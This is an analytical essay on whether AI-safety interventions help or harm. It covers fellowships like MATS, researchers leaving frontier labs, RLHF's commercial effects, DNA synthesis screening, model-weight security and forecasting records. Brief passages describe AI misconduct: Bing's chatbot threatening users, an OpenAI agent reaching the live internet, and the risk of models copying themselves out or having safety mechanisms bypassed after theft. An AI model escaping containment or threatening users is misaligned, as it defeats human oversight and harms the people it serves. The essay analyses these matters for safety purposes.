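### How many would have got there anyway

People who apply to an AI safety fellowship already care about AI safety, and the fellowships pick the strongest of them. Many would have entered the field without a fellowship. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot and Horizon. None had published a study comparing its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

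Thirty percent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have found another way into AI safety research.

A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken the job. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 out of 100 fellows end up in safety work, 60 of them would have done so anyway, and employers would have filled half of the other 20 jobs just as well. The programme has then added ten researchers, an eighth of the 80 it can advertise. None of the 17 programmes had published anything about whether employers could have hired somebody else.

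Employers may well have had other good candidates. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026 alone, though the number of people is a little lower because some do several fellowships. That is close to the size of the entire full-time field, so if 80 percent of them stayed, the field would have to grow by more than half in a year. Żurek thought the field was short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and junior fellowships produce such people only after some years.

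Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In the survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. If powerful AI is only a few years away, six months is a lot. But the survey figures are the alumni's own guesses about what would have happened without MATS, and checking them would require a comparison group.

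A comparison group already exists, because the programmes score their applicants and reject most of them. Thomas-Walters proposed using public career records to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike, because early ratings are unreliable. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior ones, the two who had done best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

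Critics of the design objected that a few exceptional fellows, far above the cut-off, may account for most of a programme's value. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. That is plausible for getting hired but less so for founding an organisation, where meeting the right partner may matter more than talent. The comparison would still be worth making, because it would take few resources and would show whether expanding these programmes brings in people who would otherwise do something else.

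Even if a perfect trial showed that a programme had its intended effect on careers, it would not show whether AI risk had fallen. Kidd noted that specialists still disagree about whether training from human feedback, one of the field's best-known inventions, was good or bad for safety, and the trial could leave that disagreement unresolved.

### From researchers to AI risk

More researchers should mean more safety research, which lowers risk unless it also speeds up dangerous capabilities or leads people to believe that an unsolved problem is solved. Some safety research does little to speed up dangerous capabilities. For example, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not make the model better at it, though even a test gives developers a target to train towards.

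Alumni also advise governments. In 2025 some GovAI alumni went to the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests supply much of the public evidence about what open models can do. Officials who understand the technology are less likely to write a useless law, but they can also provoke opposition. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows, paid largely with Open Philanthropy's money, were working in congressional offices that dealt with AI policy. Critics accused the funder of steering Congress towards its own concerns, and distrust of the people who helped to write a law might cause it to fail.

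Other alumni join frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. Kidd gave Sara Price as an example of someone MATS had really helped into a job. She now leads a team at Anthropic that trains models to be safe and is a potential mentor for Anthropic's own residency, so one successful placement can lead to others. This positive feedback is beneficial only if the first placement did good.

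Safety staff lend their employer credibility, even unintentionally. Fortune (2024) reported that a commitment to safety was helping AI companies compete for talent, after Jan Leike left OpenAI over its attitude to safety and took much the same job at Anthropic. A reputation for safety may also reassure customers and legislators. Safety staff therefore help draw talented people to a more careful company if its reputation is deserved, but help a reckless company grow if it isn't.

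About one in ten MATS alumni has cofounded an AI safety start-up. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists six of these start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. A founder's account of one decision is better evidence than a survey answer that combines "possibly" with "probably". New organisations can still change direction, particularly if they need investors, and the history of the largest ones gives reason for concern.

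### An intervention that can change its mind

A government can tighten an export control that isn't working, but programmes that place researchers rely on people who can also respond to problems themselves. A researcher who comes to believe that a project is dangerous can argue against it, refuse to work on it or resign. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that if he came to see the move as a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

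Researchers' expected impact is much higher if they can stop when their work turns out to be harmful. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of doing either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm a year throughout a ten-year career. If the researcher can never change course, the expected value is zero. If researchers whose work is harmful notice after two years and stop, a good career does 100 units of good and a bad one only 20 units of harm, so the expected value is 40.

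But a researcher's effect can also grow over a career. Suppose nobody quits, and anyone whose work makes the company money is promoted to lead a team after two years and has five times the effect from then on. If the harmful work is the kind that makes money, a bad career does 20 + (8 × 50) = 420 units of harm, a good one still does 100 units of good, and the expected value is −160. Companies tend to promote people whose work is useful to them, so this is a realistic worry about safety research that improves products.

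The worry is greater because the people who most need to change course may be the least able to see that they should. Carlsmith listed the pressures on his own judgment, including colleagues who share a view, a salary he might come to rely on, and equity in the company. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, has said that for years he played down warnings that it might be dangerous because he could not face the idea that his life's work could do harm.

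Resigning does not undo someone's earlier work either, because the company keeps the techniques they developed. People who leave to correct one mistake can also make another, for example by starting a rival company.

### Three companies founded partly out of fear

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, is the oldest company that concerns about AI safety helped create. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google bought the company in 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit, partly because they did not want Google to control such a powerful technology. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, largely in the hope of making it safer. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI with doubts about its direction and founded Anthropic in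 2021.

OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded to correct what an earlier company was doing, and each added a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a third team can raise the risk of disaster from 25 to 50 percent. The founders of a careful company would object that the model treats all teams as equally careful, while they intend to take more precautions than their competitors and show them how to do the same.

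The best quotation for critics comes from Altman, who wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, after about two decades of warning about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the idea, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, and he was not a neutral judge, but he was in a position to know why he had helped found OpenAI.

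The case for these companies depends on what others would have done without them. Google was building large neural networks before it bought DeepMind, and Google researchers working on ordinary language processing developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Somebody else might therefore have built systems like today's a few years later, with fewer safety researchers involved. Carlsmith felt worse about the present situation when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he added that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He said he was less sure than he would like that the company was good for the world.

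Anthropic's conduct can support either view. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which gave them months to repair software before an open model with some of the same abilities came out. A less careful company might have sold the model to anyone. But without Anthropic, perhaps nobody would have had such a model so soon.

### Training from human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is narrower, and the people involved have given numerical estimates. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to earn high scores from the second. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI developed it from 2017 as a step towards harder methods of alignment.

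RLHF also turned out to be very valuable commercially. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022, and *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* noted at the time that the method should interest people who cared only about capabilities, since a model with 1.3 billion parameters performed as well as one with 175 billion. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, followed in November. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were racing to build competitors.

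Critics argue that safety researchers removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models by developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF may also hide problems, because a model trained to avoid answers that look bad can still give answers that are bad in ways people don't notice.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended research on RLHF. He argued that researchers can hardly study the difficult failures of a basic method until that method works, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same machinery. He thought developers could have achieved nearly as much by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have made people underestimate AI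 for longer, and that the change would have been more abrupt when they found out. Researchers can still look for problems that RLHF hides, he argued, by studying models trained without it. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this discussion took place, thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but Habryka was counting all investment in AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Measured against that total, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano could probably accept. Christiano then guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would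 arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go disproportionately into research on the most powerful systems.

The two had come much closer to agreement than their first exchange suggested. Both thought ChatGPT had sped things up, and their estimates of the speedup differed by a few weeks. But these estimates were for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two still disagreed about how much of the speedup came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat window and to the surprise of people who had not followed the field.

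Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to provide a natural experiment in early 2023, when it insulted and threatened some of its users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that a company could not sell a chatbot without the technique. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job with the alternative. Two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained with RLHF and one without, did not allow a clean comparison either, because OpenAI might also have changed their other training data.

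One commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work did less good as well as less harm. On this argument, the work was neutral if someone else would have done it and otherwise harmful, because it sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something earlier and in a different way still matters, and that most science amounts to this. That seems right, but it means the work was net positive only if the world gained more from an early start on safety research than it lost from an early start to the commercial race.

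RLHF succeeded and a boom followed, but nearly a decade after the work began, we still don't know whether its net effect was good or bad. This is because nobody can observe how soon another team would have produced something similar, or what safety research would have looked like in the meantime. Even if people agreed on how many weeks RLHF sped up AI progress, they would still disagree about whether faster progress raises the risk. The effect of today's safety research is even harder to predict because we don't yet have its results.

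### Staying in frontier companies or leaving

In autumn 2026 this old argument became a practical question for several hundred people. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

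Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) said he was joining METR, an independent group that assesses the risks of AI systems. He doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI development while the public could not see what was happening inside the companies.

Then on 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained or influenced to leave too. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Those who left could go to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build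 AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

The main reply is that somebody else would take the job. Benton described former colleagues who felt trapped. They thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Karnofsky makes a similar argument about whole companies. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, rivals who don't believe in the risks would be delighted and might even find it easier to recruit.

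This reply is much stronger for some jobs than for others. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses a little speed until it hires a replacement, and few precautions depended on him. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may drop a test that nobody else would have insisted on. Bengio's appeal is aimed at people who put safety first, so it would tend to remove safety researchers. A badly enforced pause has the same flaw, because only the careful obey it.

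How much a company loses when cautious staff leave depends on how they influence it. If one person with access to the evidence can raise the alarm, a company with 200 such people would still be fairly safe with 100. If it takes a large block of staff to stop a launch, losing half of them could matter a great deal. OpenAI provides some evidence that large blocks have power. In November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. They weren't acting for the sake of safety, but cautious staff could make a similar threat for that reason, and they lose that leverage if they leave one at a time.

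Researchers who resign also inform the public. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement, helped by company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Researchers who stay and speak publicly can have some of the same effect, though a warning from someone still paid by the company may be less convincing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important employees still at Anthropic also agreed in public that the industry might be heading for disaster. Evan Hubinger, one of the company's senior safety researchers, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Carlsmith had worried that working there would restrict what he could say, and had negotiated the right to publish on most subjects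 without approval. These public statements suggest that staff had at least some freedom to speak in practice.

*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), applies the argument to the company rather than to individuals. Soares was unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he thought that anyone who makes this argument has a duty to do everything possible to change the situation, and that Anthropic was failing in that duty. Carlsmith had accepted part of this a year earlier. He thought that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He also thought that a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally, though he was not confident that Anthropic would do so.

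Bengio, Benton and Carlsmith give different advice, but they all think the danger is serious and that AI development needs restraint. They disagree about whether a cautious employee changes what a company does, which outsiders can't easily observe. A move like Benton's, from a company's safety team to an independent evaluator, is probably the easiest to defend, because he can still use much of what he learned and no longer helps make a product. It would be harder to defend if many others did the same and left nobody inside to act on the evaluators' findings.

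### Visas as a talent programme

Government visa schemes for skilled foreigners are a much larger kind of talent programme, and their effect on careers is better measured than that of any fellowship. For years the United States handed out many of its H-1B work visas by lottery, so economists can compare employers that won with similar ones that lost. Britta Glennon, an economist, found that multinational companies that could not get enough of these visas hired more people abroad instead, mostly in Canada, India and China. Restricting visas therefore moves some jobs out of the country along with the people.

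The effect on AI risk is much less certain. Visa officers don't select people for their concern about safety, so most AI researchers who get a visa will do ordinary AI research. If one of them moves from a Chinese company to an American one, AI development slows somewhat in China and speeds up somewhat in the United States. The American lead grows, as it does under chip controls, and it is again unclear whether American companies would use it to be more cautious. Unlike a chip control, the visa may also speed up AI development worldwide, because the researcher has more computing power at the American company.

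## Securing model weights and screening DNA orders

Security measures can act much closer to a specific harm than visas and fellowships, which affect AI risk only through what people do over whole careers. Two of these measures have a reputation for reliably reducing risk: screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can easily buy the parts of a dangerous virus, and protecting the weights of the strongest AI models from theft. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order, or a company that stops a theft, blocks one route to a catastrophe.

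However, an intervention that affects one harm directly can still affect others indirectly. Securing model weights also affects which country leads in AI and how many people control it, while screening DNA orders has almost no effect on either.

### Why an AI-designed virus still needs DNA

Many people fear that an AI model could give an amateur an expert's knowledge, or design a virus that no expert has thought of. But the model produces only information. Making a virus from it also takes the skill to handle physical material, including DNA, which usually comes from a commercial supplier.

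IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) argues for putting safeguards at the point where DNA is ordered. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, so they are not neutral. With research partners, they compared more than 200 other places to put a safeguard, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. A DNA order shows exactly what the buyer wants to make, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's intentions. Also, only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length DNA.

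*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks that suppliers make when they screen orders. Suppliers compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and review close matches. They also check the customer's identity and institution, and whether the stated purpose makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so suppliers need the second check to decide whether to fill an order that the first check flags.

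Laboratory skill is a separate barrier. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on the kind of tasks needed to build a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2 percent completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models dated from summer 2025, and today's are much stronger. As long as most amateurs fail in the laboratory anyway, screening DNA orders will stop few who would otherwise have succeeded, but it becomes more valuable as AI gets better at teaching laboratory skill.

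### The screening rules in late 2026

The American government first published voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 led to a screening requirement for federally funded researchers, which an order by President Trump set aside in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the terms. Life scientists with federal money may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep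 records for at least eight years. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and companies can still buy from anyone, though two bipartisan bills in Congress could close that gap. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins also expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad. In one small, early example from the IFP report, a German supplier said it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

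### Whether screening can backfire

The obvious way for screening to fail is displacement, meaning that an attacker turned away by one supplier goes to another. IFP's report treats this as a matter of coverage, and a simplified version of its model shows why. Suppose that an attacker picks suppliers at random, that a share *c* of them screen, and that screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders. An order is then blocked with probability *b* = 0.9*c*. Suppose also that half of the attackers who are blocked give up or get caught, and the rest try again. The probability *P* that an attacker eventually succeeds satisfies P = (1 − b) + ½bP, which gives

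P = (1 − b)/(1 − ½b).

| Share of suppliers that screen | Attackers who eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 32% |

Raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent stops only five more attackers in a hundred, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent stops twelve more. IFP likewise found that patchy screening "buys us almost nothing", and set a target of 80 percent. The United States has 25 percent of the suppliers, China 33 percent and the EU 11 percent. Even complete coverage in all three would reach only 69 percent, so meeting the target would also require voluntary screening or screening in other countries.

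The table also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. If they can, they all succeed at any coverage short of 100 percent. IFP's report therefore opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, and compares screening to a hidden radio transmitter that American police used to recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The comparison is a bit generous, because a car thief steals repeatedly and risks arrest each time, while someone who wants a pathogen may need to succeed only once. The new American policy may make it harder to hide which suppliers screen, since researchers have to know which ones are certified.

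Screening may have no benefit if attackers switch to unscreened suppliers, but the switch can't easily make screening harmful, because they could have used those suppliers anyway.

AI could also weaken screening by helping people disguise what they order. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that thousands of AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past screening software. A patch closed most of the gap. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four patched tools under harder conditions. Two already exceeded the American standard at the time, and upgrades improved the others. These results are encouraging, but more rounds of evasion and patching will probably follow. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening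 may hold for many years but that progress in protein design will gradually undermine it, which again shrinks the benefit towards zero without turning it into a harm.

Screening is most likely to do real harm through false reassurance. A government that trusts it may spend less on vaccines and hospitals, and an AI company may relax its own biological safeguards because it expects somebody else to catch the order. If screening prevents one attack in five, it does net harm only if the remaining attacks become more than 25 percent likelier to end in catastrophe, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A measure few politicians have heard of seems unlikely to cause a change that large, but the possibility isn't absurd. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, speaking to *Science* about the November policy, warned that screening is only one tool among many and that vaccines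 and hospital preparedness need more money.

The burden on research is easier to estimate. IFP's report cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so the human check adds 7 to 20 percent to the price and the assisted one adds less than 2 percent. Legitimate orders will sometimes wait for review, and university biosafety officers will have more to do, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out in the same *Science* article. Some of the delayed work will be on vaccines. The burden would outweigh the benefit only if delaying many harmless projects by a few days mattered more than stopping the occasional dangerous one.

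A British cost-benefit analysis cited in IFP's report estimates a gain of £3.50 for every £1 spent and a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply annual costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. Most of the uncertainty is in the benefits, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

### What a thief of model weights gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's supervision, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes, and can bypass its safety mechanisms. An open release also makes this possible, but a thief usually keeps the model private, so outside researchers and defenders gain nothing, and the developer may not know that anyone has a copy.

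How much a thief gains by stealing a model's weights depends on what is available for free. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a criminal who steals a closed model that the public can already use gets a head start of about that length, and still needs chips to run it. A thief who steals a model that the company has not released gets a longer head start.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), written for the research institute RAND, is the standard reference on preventing such thefts. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company. It also defines five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably keep out.

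| Level | Attackers the developer can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Level 5 is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

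Outsiders cannot easily check how secure the companies are, but the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that account, which relies on two unnamed people. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. Either rating means that they can, or nearly can, keep out most criminals but cannot reliably keep out a capable government.

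Better protection for weights leaves other routes open to rivals. American security agencies warned in September that six Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models through large-scale distillation, which doesn't require stealing weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable methods can also pass to a rival in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival who finds one route closed can try another, just as a buyer refused by one DNA supplier can try the next. This makes weight security less effective, but not harmful.

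### The lead that security protects

Weight security could instead do harm by protecting the leading developers' advantage over their rivals. Developers can use that advantage, like the lead from chip controls, to move faster or to be more cautious. But a company that knows a rival could steal its model at any time has little reason to spend months testing it, because the rival won't wait.

Security also keeps the strongest models in the hands of a few people, some of whom might want to use them to seize power. High security means that fewer employees can see what their company is building. If cautious staff restrain a company by noticing problems and objecting, this makes them less effective. A company could partly avoid this by limiting who can copy the weights while letting many people see how the model behaves.

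ynet reports that stronger security could cost AI companies a lot. If only the careful companies pay for it, they will slow down unilaterally. A security requirement for every leading developer would avoid this.

Barriers that stop people from taking weights out of a building should also make it harder for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers, and this benefit doesn't depend on the race. Such barriers do have gaps, as when OpenAI's agent got onto the live internet in September.

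Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing theft is certain to remove 2 units of risk, by keeping models away from criminals and making it harder for the models to copy themselves. Suppose also that the protected lead removes another 5 units if the leader uses it to be cautious and adds 5 if the leader uses it to go faster. If *p* is the probability of caution, the expected reduction in risk is 2 + 5p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when *p* is above 30 percent. Without the certain 2 units, *p* would have to exceed 50 percent. So weight security can be worth supporting even for somebody fairly pessimistic about what the leaders will do, although that person still can't know whether it will help or harm. At *p* = 40 percent, the expected effect is beneficial, but there is a 60 percent chance that the actual effect is harmful.

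The balance also changes with the security level. Up to level 3, the attackers are mostly criminals and insiders, and keeping the strongest models from them seems good whatever one's view of AI races. Levels 4 and 5 defend against rival states. Keeping a hostile government from using a stolen model for cyberattacks is valuable on any view, but most of what these levels add for AI risk probably comes from preserving the lead over those states. Since the largest companies seem to be near level 3 already, much of the remaining work is at levels 4 and 5, where it is harder to know whether the net effect is good or bad.

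### Agreement and scrutiny

Mandatory DNA screening has broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter supporting it, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and executives of companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

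That could mean the sign is knowable, or that few people have looked for reasons against it. The second explanation has some support. According to IFP's report, fewer than 50 people in the world work full time on DNA synthesis security, and most of them presumably want screening to succeed. Some of the signatories also had their own interests in a screening law. It puts the burden on another industry, which suits AI companies, and DNA makers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the dangers. The most direct evidence is also secret, because the researchers who tested suppliers in several studies have withheld the results to avoid helping attackers.

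But critics have examined the November policy, and their objections suggest that it will do too little, not that it will make an attack more likely. Esvelt objected that it is vague in places and covers only federally funded researchers. Gronvall objected that it applies only in the United States and doesn't address other ways of making a pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. If these critics had found a serious way for the policy to raise the risk, they would have said so.

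People can agree on weight security while disagreeing about why it helps. Someone who wants American companies to beat China can support it so that they can move ahead without having their weights stolen, while someone who wants those companies to slow down can support it because it makes waiting safer. If the companies do move ahead, the second person may come to regret supporting it. Supporters of DNA screening, by contrast, all expect it to reduce the number of dangerous orders filled. The main works on weight security also deal with how to prevent theft and largely assume that preventing it is good. Agreement on weight security is therefore weaker evidence that its net effect is positive, at least above level 3.

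### The price of a clear sign

Expert forecasts give some idea of how much screening might achieve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA screening. By these medians, the two safeguards together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added. The study doesn't give a figure for screening alone.

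But most epidemics of that size would not be global catastrophes. Suppose that screening accounts for half of the 0.85 points, and that one such epidemic in 50 would grow into a catastrophe on the scale people mean when they talk about AI risk. Screening then removes 0.0085 percentage points of risk a year, or about 0.09 over a decade. If the total risk is 5 to 10 percent, as in the surveys of AI researchers, that is less than 2 percent of it. If one epidemic in five grew that large, the share would be between 9 and 17 percent. Changing these guesses greatly changes the size of the effect but not its sign.

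Someone can be sure of an effect's sign even when the effect is small, because confidence depends on the ratio of the expected effect to its uncertainty. The imaginary intervention with ten side channels had an expected effect of −10 but was only 78 percent likely to lower risk. A measure with a tenth of that expected effect, −1, and a standard deviation of 0.4 is more than 99 percent likely to lower it.

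Measures with a clear sign tend to have small effects, because a measure that changes a large part of AI risk usually has to change how fast companies build AI, who is ahead or who is in control, and each of these affects risk through several channels. DNA screening changes none of the three. It also does nothing to prevent a coup by people who control a powerful AI, and does very little about an AI system that escapes control, unless that system needs a biological virus. But for someone who thinks engineered pandemics are the main danger from AI, screening has both a clear sign and a large effect.

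A measure may not stay worthwhile forever, even if its net effect is clearly positive. Sentinel Bio has championed screening for years, but Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, wrote that it could become less robust than they had hoped, and that they would then be willing to give it lower priority. If AI makes it easy to disguise orders, money spent on screening will still do no harm, but it might have done more good elsewhere.

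Ten measures that each removed a different 2 percent of AI risk would together remove a fifth of it, but nine more like DNA screening are hard to find. Screening works because so many routes to an engineered pandemic involve buying synthetic DNA, which a few hundred companies sell. The nearest equivalent for the risk of losing control of AI is the supply of advanced chips, and governments can hardly restrict that supply without also affecting the AI race.

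## How well people have forecast AI progress and the effects of policies

The figures for what DNA screening might achieve and Gan's figures for a pause both started from specialists' forecasts. How far to trust such forecasts depends on how well people have done at the same kind of task. The simplest task is to predict a quantity, such as next year's AI revenue. Predicting the effect of an action, such as how many extra people a fellowship brings into AI safety, is harder because it requires comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Judging whether an intervention helps or harms overall also requires predicting whether that effect will make a distant event, such as an AI catastrophe, more or less likely.

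Researchers have scored many thousands of forecasts of quantities and experimental results, but hardly any forecasts of whether an intervention's net effect would be positive or negative. Anyone who trusts a forecaster's judgment on that question is therefore relying mostly on the forecaster's success at easier tasks.

### How fast forecasters thought AI would progress

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, but only slightly. What they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

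| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
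| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | 2026 |

The errors differ greatly in size. Superforecasters were off by some months on revenue, while the AI researchers were off by 28 years on mathematics. The errors may not all be in the same direction, because Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion could turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

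Many of the misses probably have the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the new one continued. This one surprise made predictions about several tests wrong, and anyone who had expected the faster trend to last did well on all of them. The table is therefore weaker evidence of who forecasts well than it would be if the errors were independent.

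In 2022, an older and broader tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6 percent. Superforecasters had given 2.3 percent to one of those results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

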